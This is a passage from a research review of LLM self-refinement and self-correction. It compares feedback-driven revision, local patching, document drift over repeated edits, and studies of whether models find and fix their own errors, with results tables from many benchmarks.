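| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 237 and 211 | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 56.2 | 51.2 | 219 and 281 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 65.4 | 69.4 | 197 and 123 | 26.7% |

One round of this feedback raised scores by 8 to 15 points. It led the agents to satisfy 35 to 40 percent of the criteria they had missed, whereas a request for one item targets only one. The losses were also smaller than in Mr Dre. LangChain's agent running on GPT-4.1-mini lost 14.5 percent of its satisfied criteria in the first revision, compared with a break rate of 38.6 percent in Mr Dre. Part of the difference may be that Sabharwal and colleagues counted each criterion as either met or unmet, so their figure excludes falls from full to partial coverage. The tasks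 and the judge also differed.

The second revision helped much less, and GPT-4.1 lost more criteria than it gained. It practically wrote a new report, keeping less than 2 percent of the five-word sequences and 27 percent of the cited web addresses from its previous one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept far more of both and lost far fewer criteria. This supports the idea that full rewrites cause the losses, although three models are too few to settle it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also did about four times as many web searches for its first draft as the GPT models did, so the models differed in more than how much text they kept.

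A second revision mainly helped reports that were still poor. For GPT-4.1, the reports that improved had averaged 44.7 after the first revision, and those that didn't had averaged 66.2. Some of this difference is probably chance, since a report that scored high by luck will tend to score lower next time, but a good report also has more content to lose.

### Replacing only the faulty part

In a local edit, the model specifies which passage to replace and writes only the replacement. An ordinary program inserts it, so the rest of the text stays unchanged.

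Yang's PatchWrite shows a model a scientific paper with numbered lines and lets it replace up to 40 consecutive lines at a time. The program accepts the edit only if the paper still compiles and every citation and experimental figure matches an approved list or the experiment's records. Otherwise it restores the last good version. When a model proposed edits for 192 planted faults, the program accepted 75 percent. The rest failed because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the edit format didn't allow. With a clearer instruction, the program accepted every edit, but only 84.9 percent passed a strict test of whether the fault was gone.

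An edit can also change the wrong part of a document. Many coding tools use search-and-replace, in which the model quotes the old text and supplies the new. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested this format with edits derived from the correct final version, so the results did not depend on the model's judgement. Of the 97 edits, 11 failed, all because the quoted text appeared more than once in the document. Identifying text by line number avoids this problem, but the program has to renumber the lines after each change.

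The best direct comparison of local patches and whole-answer rewrites found only a small difference. *MemMend* (2026) describes a system that revises answers to questions about stored conversations and other memories, and tests both methods on the same 886 questions. Local patches scored 0.8 points higher on word overlap with the correct answers, but there was no clear difference in quality as judged by a model. Local patches may have a larger advantage in long reports, because short answers have little unrelated content for a rewrite to lose.

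Local edits are less suitable when a correction affects the whole text. If a trial summary concludes that patients tolerated the drug well, adding a sentence about six patients who stopped treatment makes the summary contradict itself. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) compares local repair with full rewriting on news summaries outdated by later events. Local repair improved the old summaries, especially when a figure or someone's status had changed, but writing a new summary worked best overall because many of the stories had changed more broadly. A loop could use local edits for isolated gaps and save full rewrites, followed by a check of all the earlier content, for changes to the main conclusion.

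### Damage over many edits

Small losses can add up when a model edits the same document repeatedly. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate texts into another language and back 100 times. One news story was originally about a lorry driver fined after his load wrecked a £50,000 car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation. Tighter instructions and less randomness reduced the drift. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and translation gives them more chances to change the wording than ordinary editing does.

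Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, ran a more realistic test on much stronger models. They collected real documents from 52 fields and wrote pairs of editing tasks that should cancel out. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect editor would recover the original, so any difference is damage. After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, the documents kept the following shares of their content:

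| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |

The last three models, all leading ones in early 2026, lost about a quarter of the content on average. Sudden drops of at least 10 points accounted for about 80 percent of the damage. Many edits therefore go well, and a few spot checks could easily miss the bad ones. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. A check for missing items alone would catch little of the damage from the strongest models.

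Models did worse on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 percent on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 percent on those of 10,000. Tools for reading and writing files and running code didn't help, and GPT-5.4's score dropped from 71.5 to 68.3 percent when it had them. But the models often used the tools to rewrite whole files, so this didn't test strictly local edits.

Many of the tasks also required reorganising the whole file, which is more likely to damage a document than adding a missing fact. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and points out that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools. Python code was already an exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly.

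Systems that keep notes for their own later use face the same risk. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe an agent that rewrote all its accumulated notes after each task. In a single step, the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent it had reached with no notes. They instead store the notes as separate numbered entries. The model writes only new or changed entries, and an ordinary program merges them with the rest. A refinement loop could similarly store a report as separate sections and let the model change only the relevant one.

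### Correct feedback that doesn't help

So far the agents have nearly always added what they were asked for, but models do less well when they have to solve a problem again. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback based on the correct answer and any available worked solution, and a filter removed the final answer from the feedback. Accuracy could not fall between attempts because the loop stopped once a model answered correctly.

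Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the score a model would reach if it used all the sound feedback. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points short of that score. Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 still got wrong on four of the tests. It attributed between 62.8 and 100 percent of these errors to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback.

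Jiang and colleagues call this resistance, but a model that receives a correct hint about a hard problem may be unable to finish the solution. In RefineBench's guided tests, where most large models exceeded 90 percent, the feedback identified exactly what the answer lacked, which left the models much less to work out.

They found no clear link between this failure and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Making the answers more random helped little. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any the model had already tried helped more, but still left accuracy below the target.

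Results on more ordinary requests also depend on the model. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions with and without a user's feedback on 1,000 naturalistic examples. With feedback, the share of problems fixed rose from 70 to 89 percent for a large model and from 26 to 53 percent for a small one. The small model gained more but still left almost half the problems unfixed, so a new version in a loop may not address every feedback item.

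If the same item fails several times, giving it to the same model again is unlikely to help much. Jiang and colleagues found that different models got stuck on largely different questions, so a second model is worth trying.

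## When the model checks its own work without help

In most of the experiments so far, a user, a grader or a detector told the model what to change. A loop would be cheaper and easier to build if the model could work that out from just the task and its own draft. This is called intrinsic self-correction, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether it improves answers.

### The 2023 experiments

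Huang and colleagues tested models on three sets of questions for which earlier papers had reported large gains: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA), and questions that combine facts from several articles (HotpotQA), which the models had to answer from memory. Each model answered, reviewed its answer, then answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. In one version, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key, as in the earlier papers. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

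| Model and questions | First answer | Two rounds, with the answer key | Two rounds, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, combined facts | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, combined facts | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

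Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. Scores fell most on everyday knowledge questions, where the wrong options often look relevant too. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards one of them.

Two of their examples show how this can happen. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When asked to find problems with this answer, it reported a mistake and changed the answer to a wrong one. Given the same request on a problem about party bags, it again reported a mistake, this time a real one, and corrected its answer from $18 to $24.

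A more neutral request did less harm to a stronger model. After two rounds of being asked to verify whether its answer was correct, GPT-4-Turbo had one fewer right answer out of 200 in mathematics and one fewer in everyday knowledge. With the same wording, Llama 2's accuracy in mathematics still fell from 62.0 to 41.5 percent. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings on these two models, and none improved accuracy.

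### A fair first draft

A loop can also appear to work because the first prompt was poor. In Self-Refine's test with 20 to 30 required words, the first prompt didn't clearly say that the text must include all of them, but the feedback listed the missing ones. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5, and revision raised the share of required words in the text from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. When they added a plain instruction to the first prompt to include all the words, the first draft contained 81.8 percent of them, and revising it with Self-Refine's feedback prompts lowered the share to 75.1 percent. This is a good reason to state every known requirement in the first prompt when using a loop that looks for missing content.

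Kamoi and colleagues made this a general condition for testing self-correction. The loop has to start from the best draft the model could have written with the same resources. A study that lets the model search the web only while revising doesn't meet this condition, because the model could have searched before drafting. They also rule out the use of answer keys. Under these conditions, they found no fair demonstration of self-correction by prompted models on general tasks in papers published up to May 2024.

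They did expect exceptions where checking is much easier than answering. A model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately, and a model asked for an arithmetic expression equal to 24 can calculate the value of its answer. They also pointed out that most studies of intrinsic self-correction had used very simple feedback prompts, so the negative results didn't rule out that better checks could work.

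Extra computation can also account for a gain. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's solutions to school mathematics problems. This debate used nine responses in total and raised accuracy from 76.7 percent for a single answer to 83.0 percent. A majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2 percent.

### A thousand problems with hidden checklists

RefineBench extended this work to newer models and to tasks such as essays. Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 problems in 11 fields from bar exams, Korean university entrance essays, a collection of statistics problems and a set of very hard expert questions. Mathematics makes up 32 percent of the problems, humanities and social science 19 percent, and law 14 percent. Answers are graded against checklists that average 9.9 items. Experts reviewed a sample of the items and judged 96.1 percent appropriate.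 GPT-4.1, which did the grading, agreed with human judgments 90 percent of the time.

The researchers tested 34 models over five turns, which means a first answer and up to four revisions. Without guidance, the prompt simply asked the model to keep refining its answer, or to say that nothing was left to refine. In the guided version, it listed the checklist items that the previous answer had failed. The main score is the share of answers that meet every item:

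| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no guidance | Fifth turn, told the failed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Without guidance, 14 of the 34 models improved and 20 got worse, none by more than 2.6 points. The models that improved included nine of the 11 proprietary reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

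This score counts an answer that meets nine items out of ten as a failure, but the average share of items met reveals few partial improvements that the score misses. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 72.5 to 71.4 percent while its share of complete answers rose, so its revisions completed some answers and damaged others. All 13 models without extended reasoning met fewer items at the end than at the start. GPT-5 did improve, from 53.4 to 58.6 percent.

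DeepSeek-R1's share of items met fell from 44.8 to 34.5 percent, mostly in its second revision. Lee and colleagues report that in that revision, 19.1 percent of all items went from met to unmet and 8.1 percent went the other way. The model therefore failed about 43 percent of the items it had previously met. The score for complete answers barely changed, from 8.1 to 7.9 percent, so it does not reflect this loss.

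The models also stopped too soon. They typically marked the work as finished around the third or fourth turn, although none had completed a third of its answers. Making them continue might not help much, since models that took more turns tended to have lower final scores. Weaker models may simply take longer to stop, though, so the extra turns didn't necessarily lower the scores.

Law was a partial exception. On 142 law problems, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points, or about eleven more complete answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, or about seven. Bar-exam essays follow well-known conventions, which may help a model predict what the grader wants. But GPT-5 did poorly at revising its law answers and better in mathematics and statistics, so the pattern may not be general.

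### What the feedback gives away

Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often fix their answers but fail to identify what needs fixing. The gap between guided and unguided results seems to support this, but the guided prompt reveals the grading criteria as well as the faults in the draft.

Another of their tests helps separate the two. They gave two models the whole checklist at the revision stage, without marking which items the draft had failed. Each model had to check its own answer against the list and decide when to stop.

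| What the model received | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 4.7% | 29.5% |
| Fifth turn, request to refine only | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| Fifth turn, whole checklist | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| Fifth turn, failed items only | 69.7% | 94.7% |

When given the items it had failed, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 65.2 points over its first answer. The checklist alone produced 46.3 of those points, or about 70 percent, and the proportion was nearly the same for Llama. The models could find many of their own errors once they had the checklist, so much of their apparent inability to find errors came from not having the grader's criteria.

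The remaining gap, about 19 points for Gemini and 21 for Llama, is a better measure of how much the models missed when checking. It is still imperfect because the guided models also received a fresh list after every revision, and those with the whole checklist could stop early.

Some checklists also give away the answer. For a biology question about which three of eight examples of mimicry and related traits are valid, one checklist item is whether the response lists only the correct examples, "i.e., 1, 4, and 8". In the guided version, the researchers turned failed items into instructions by changing "Does the response…" to "The response should…", so a model that failed this item would receive the solution. Other items only describe what a good answer does, such as giving a valid reason for each claim. But in their instructions for writing the checklists, Lee and colleagues asked for very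 specific items, including particular knowledge and intermediate conclusions, so more items probably contain parts of the answer.

When models were given feedback on only half of each checklist, they fixed the items they were told about but made little progress on the rest. This suggests that a list of faults doesn't lead a model to review the whole answer more carefully.

RefineBench gives the model the checklist only after its first answer. The model might have written a much better first draft with the checklist from the start, as happened when Huang and colleagues clarified the word-list prompt. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 75.8 percent required a second draft.

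### Finding an error and fixing it

A more direct way to separate finding errors from fixing them is to compare how often a model changes wrong answers with how often it changes right ones. Tao, Friedland and colleagues made this comparison in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), using 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning. For each question, the model chose which of four explanations best matched a given answer. It then received its choice and explanation, and could keep or change the choice.

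The five models, from 2024 and early 2025, revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. They evidently had some ability to recognise their errors, yet their accuracy barely changed.

A model can lose accuracy by checking its own work even if it is much more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions right, then changes 30 percent of its wrong answers and 5 percent of its right ones. It changes six wrong answers, and if a third of those changes succeed, it gains two right answers. It also changes four right answers, all of which become wrong, so it ends up with 78 right.

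Tao and colleagues then removed the problem of finding errors by telling the model whether its answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct one. A model that discarded its wrong answer and picked at random from the other three would be right 33.3 percent of the time. The actual repair rates were:

| Model | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 16.8% |
| Mistral Large | 17.1% |
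| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |

The weaker models did worse than random guessing even after being told their answers were wrong. They had already answered these questions incorrectly, so guessing is a harder baseline to beat than it seems. But the result shows that models can't always fix an error once someone points it out. The failed hints in Jiang and colleagues' experiments on hard problems also support this.

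The questions left room for improvement, since people who followed the same procedure improved from 83.0 to 88.0 percent on average. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, which Tao and colleagues tested separately, didn't improve reliably either.

Revision did more harm when the models guessed a film review's rating on a scale from 1 to 10. All five moved further from the true ratings on average. The prompt caused part of this by asking the model to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. When a different prompt told it to change the rating only if it found a specific error, it made far fewer changes and lost less accuracy.

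When a model checks its own answer, the second pass adds computation, which the model can use to work out something that the task already implies. Similarly, someone who multiplies two numbers can catch a mistake by checking the result by division, without any new information. Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't become more certain of the right answer by rereading its own, because this adds no information, but this is too strong as a general rule.

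### Where revision did help

Stav and colleagues looked for tasks where a second pass of this kind might help. They tested five models from 2025 and 2026 on logical formulas, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and three word games. They scored BBEH's open and multiple-choice questions separately, making seven tests in all.

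The formulas were satisfiability problems, where every clause has to hold. A small example is

$$(x_1 \lor \lnot x_2) \land (x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_3)$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Suppose the draft makes $x_1$ and $x_3$ true and $x_2$ false. Substituting these values shows that the third clause fails. Making $x_3$ false repairs that clause but breaks the second one, so the model must also make $x_2$ true. It can check every step from the formula alone, and the check also identifies where the fault is.

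The table gives scores before and after revision. All are percentages except the Codenames scores, which are the number of correct guesses minus the number of wrong ones. For Wordle and Hangman, they are percentages of the maximum score. "Gemini Pro" means Gemini 3 Pro on some tests and 2.5 Pro on others, because the model chosen first became unavailable during the study.

| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
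|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Wordle | 1.8 → 0.3 | 30.7 → 36.5 | 3.9 → 6.0 | 8.8 → 27.5 | 42.3 → 43.7 |
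| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

Scores rose in 31 of the 35 comparisons, and Stav and colleagues found 19 of the gains statistically significant. Mistral made the largest gain, from 34.62 to 64.96 percent on the formulas. It corrected about half of its wrong solutions there and changed 6 percent of its right ones to wrong ones. On BBEH's multiple-choice questions, the same model corrected 12 percent of its wrong answers and changed 35 percent of its right answers to wrong ones.

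Not every gain in the table shows that a model recognised its errors. On 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 22 right answers to 27, losing 17 of the original 22 and gaining 22 new ones. This looks more like a second round of guessing than careful correction. When a model has so few right answers to lose, even nearly random changes do little harm.

The wording of the revision prompt may also have contributed to the gain. The first prompt for the logical formulas told the model to analyse the formula and satisfy every clause. The revision prompt told it to act as a strict, sceptical verifier, check the clauses one by one, and make sure that every variable had a value. These instructions add no facts about the problem, but they describe a better way of working, so including them in the first prompt might have produced some of the gain without a second draft.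 Stav and colleagues also didn't compare revision with other ways of using the extra computation.

### Verifiability as a predictor

BBEH contains 23 kinds of task, which allowed Stav and colleagues to look for what the successful ones had in common. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated each kind from 1 to 100, in comparison with the others, on how much reasoning it required and how easily someone could verify an answer. The two judges ranked the tasks very similarly. A selection of the results, with the gain averaged over the five models, looks like this:

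| Task | Reasoning | Verifiability | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-grid puzzles | 97 | 36 | +16.2 points |
| Working out who is lying | 89 | 62 | +13.4 |
| Counting objects | 34 | 70 | +10.1 |
| Sorting words | 46 | 74 | +7.9 |
| Completing bracket sequences | 66 | 83 | +3.1 |
| Recognising geometric shapes | 90 | 32 | −2.1 |
| Recognising sarcasm | 22 | 18 | −3.4 |
| Recommending films | 12 | 8 | −4.3 |

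Across all 23 tasks, the average gain had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the verifiability rating and 0.54 with the reasoning rating. Accuracy on the first attempt had almost no correlation with the gain (0.05), so the higher-rated tasks didn't gain more just because they had more errors to fix.

The ratings are still a rough guide. Bracket sequences were the easiest to verify but improved by only 3.1 points, and performance on geometric shapes fell despite the task's high reasoning score. The correlation between verifiability and improvement varied from 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro, which had less room to improve. The clearest pattern was that models gained almost nothing or got worse on tasks that needed little reasoning and were hard to verify.

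Before running any tests, someone building a loop could consider whether the model will be able to tell if it succeeded. A request to check that a report includes every section heading in its instructions has a good chance of working, but a request to make the report more insightful has a much poorer one, because the model has no clear way to judge the result.

### Changing nearly every clue

In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words and away from the others. Many clues can be reasonable, and the clue giver can't know how the partner will interpret one. When asked to reconsider its clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7 percent of them, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues suggest that designers who see a revision rate this high should re-examine the revision prompt or the task setup.

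A high revision rate doesn't prove that self-refinement failed. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85.0 percent of its clues and improved, while Gemini Pro changed 38.4 percent and improved more. The result depends on whether the new clues are better than the old ones, which the revision rate alone doesn't measure.

In Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word, Mistral's revision rate was 0.0 percent, yet its average score fell from 1.8 to 0.3 percent. Revision can hardly have caused this drop, so the smallest differences in the table may be variation between runs.

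### How both findings can hold

The experiments disagree less than they appear to, because the models had different things to check against. The formula in a satisfiability problem contains everything needed to check an answer, while RefineBench grades answers against a checklist that the model can't see. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the checklist made the task more like checking a formula, and its share of complete answers rose from 31.3 to 75.8 percent. The exceptions that Kamoi and colleagues described in 2024 fit the same pattern.

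A model doesn't need a written standard if it can work out the standard by calculation. Lee and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 gained 13.4 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but only 0.8 on RefineBench. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is about four more right answers. Even in mathematics, a model may miss a mistake in a step it is able to check. School mathematics should also be fairly easy to check, but the models Huang and colleagues tested still got worse at it. Those models were much older, and one of the prompts in the study assumed that the answer contained problems.

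Starting accuracy also differed, from 95.5 percent for GPT-4 on school mathematics to about a third for Mistral on the formulas, so a far larger share of GPT-4's answers could change from right to wrong.

For long texts, the evidence is still closer to RefineBench's results than to the formulas. Stav and colleagues didn't test summaries, essays or other long writing. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs. Refinement mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. Gains in how well the translation conveyed the original were smaller and less consistent, so a text can read better after revision and still lack what the first draft left out.

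### Models from late 2026

Recent models still vary widely in how well they revise their own choices. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on designing computer systems that run language models for many users. The model had to choose the best of four designs with the help of a simulator, a program that predicts how each would perform. The researchers had introduced an error into the simulator that made its recommendation wrong in half of the 58 problems, so a model couldn't do well by always trusting or always rejecting it.

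Each model had to review its choice after making it. It received no new evidence, but it could open files it had skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest models in the test, improved mainly by returning to sound recommendations they had first rejected.

These gains are real, but they may come partly from a hint in the review prompt, which included a request to name any limitation of the simulator that mattered to the decision. The first prompt hadn't mentioned limitations. As with the word lists in Self-Refine, a fair comparison would put the same request in the first prompt.

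Reasoning models also revise before they give an answer. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese picture puzzles, compares the first answer a model favours in its written reasoning with its final answer. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong answers and changed 6 of 101 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 8.4 points. The older Qwen 3.7 Plus corrected 20 of 203 wrong answers and changed 4 right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash had almost no net gain. The comparison covers only puzzles where the reasoning contained an identifiable early answer, so the rates may not hold for other puzzles.

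Such a model may already have fixed the errors it can easily find before it produces a draft. Stav and colleagues offer this as one possible reason for Gemini Pro's small gains. When the same model then checks the draft, it has fewer errors left to catch, and those are the ones its earlier checking missed.

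## Why models overlook their own errors

A model can miss an error in its own draft because it lacks the knowledge needed to detect it, or because it has that knowledge but fails to apply it to its own text. A refinement loop needs a better checker or more information in the first case, but in the second it may only need to present the draft to the model in a different form.

### Detecting, locating and fixing

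To correct a draft, a model has to detect an error, locate it and fix it. Suppose a draft solution multiplies 12 by 3 to get 36, then subtracts 6 and gets 28. The model has to recognise that 28 is wrong, trace the error to the subtraction, and replace 28 with 30. To locate an omission, the model has to work out what is missing, which is often most of the work of correcting it.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three models on 500 of the more complex school mathematics problems in GSM8K. For each wrong solution, the model had to judge whether it was correct and, in a separate prompt, check it and correct any errors. Li also asked the model to name the faulty step, then used its answer as a hint for the correction.

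| | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 66.4% | 70.4% | 94.0% |
| Wrong answers tested | 168 | 148 | 30 |
| Wrong answers the model called incorrect | 81.5% | 10.1% | 56.7% |
| Repaired without a hint | 26.8% | 29.1% | 16.7% |
| Repaired with the model's own hint | 15.5% | 12.8% | 26.7% |
| Repaired within three rounds | 67.9% | 60.8% | 20.0% |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired almost three times as many errors as it detected, so it must have repaired some that it had not detected. The correction prompt may have helped it notice errors it had missed when asked for a verdict, or the model may have solved the problem again and happened to get a different answer. GPT-3.5 detected more errors than it repaired, but its high detection rate is hard to interpret because the test included only wrong solutions. A model that called every solution incorrect would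 have scored 100 percent on detection.

Li doesn't report how often the models named the right step, so the experiment tests their ability to locate errors only indirectly, through the effect of the hints on repair rates. The hints lowered the repair rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude, perhaps because wrong hints led the models to correct the wrong step. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors with hints and five without.

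### Do stronger models repair a smaller share?

DeepSeek was by far the most accurate model and repaired the smallest share of its errors without a hint. Li calls this the *accuracy-correction paradox*. Li's *error depth hypothesis* is that weaker models make many shallow errors, such as slips in arithmetic, which they can fix by rechecking, while stronger models mostly make deeper errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, which remain after rechecking. Calculation errors made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors and 22 percent of DeepSeek's.

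The evidence for this difference is thin, because each model classified its own errors. DeepSeek's percentages (44, 33 and 22) also can't cover all 30 of its errors, since they don't all correspond to whole numbers of errors. They would fit nine errors divided into four, three and two.

A simpler explanation is that a strong model solves the easy problems on its first attempt, so its remaining errors are on problems that would be hard for any model. Comparing repair rates only on problems that all three models got wrong could distinguish the two explanations. If the rates were similar, the difficulty of the problems would explain the paradox. If DeepSeek still repaired fewer, its errors might be deeper. Li doesn't report this comparison.

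The paradox may also not be real. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the 95 percent confidence interval for its repair rate is wide, from 6 to 35 percent, and includes the rates of both other models. Three more repairs would have put it level with GPT-3.5. When Tao and colleagues told models which of their answers were wrong, the strongest model repaired the largest share.

### The same error from another speaker

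Changing who appears to have made an error tests more directly whether a model has the knowledge to correct it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. One model explained that the answer is 2 when the user stated that 1 + 1 is 3, but ended its turn without correcting the error when its own reply began with the same statement.

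The *blind spot* is the share of this ability that the model loses when the error is in its own reply:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

Tsui tested 14 openly available models that answer without extended reasoning, and the blind spot averaged 64.5 percent. The average accuracy on the three sets of questions was:

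| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics with planted errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics with real errors by other models | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they left in their own replies. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, even though the error still appeared to be the model's own. But every question contained an error, so the test doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

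In two small models, Tsui also measured how internal activity differed, on average, when the model processed an error in the user's message rather than in its own reply, then shifted the activity towards the user-message state. On school mathematics, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 1.9 percent to as much as 31.4 percent, while random shifts of the same size had almost no effect. The model's internal record of who is speaking therefore affects whether it corrects an error. "Wait" barely shifted activity in this direction, so it seems to work in another way.

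The average blind spot is a poor guide to how a refinement loop would perform, because Tsui doesn't ask the model to check anything. A user's message calls for a response, while a reply that already contains an answer looks finished. Tsui acknowledges that the test can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. Many loops, including Self-Refine, paste the draft into a new prompt that asks for feedback, so they may already avoid much of the problem.

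The errors weren't really the model's own either. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 percent, depending on the model and the set of errors. They could have caught the errors they corrected the first time, but didn't. They failed to correct the rest even when the errors appeared to come from another speaker, possibly because they lacked the knowledge to do so.

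Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot. Tsui attributes this to training data with many examples of models correcting themselves.

### Relabelling a claim during a check

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's written reasoning. They kept only the cases in which the model continued without correcting the claim, then asked it to audit its reasoning and to name and correct any wrong intermediate result.

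In the control condition, the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning. In the other four, the researchers also repeated it, character for character, as a user's message, a user's message beginning with "Wait", the output of a calculator, or an entry in a block marked "memory". A judge model counted a success only if the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. There were 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. Some of the success rates were:

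| Model and task | Own reasoning only | User's message | Calculator | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 0.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic puzzles | 0.0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
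| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

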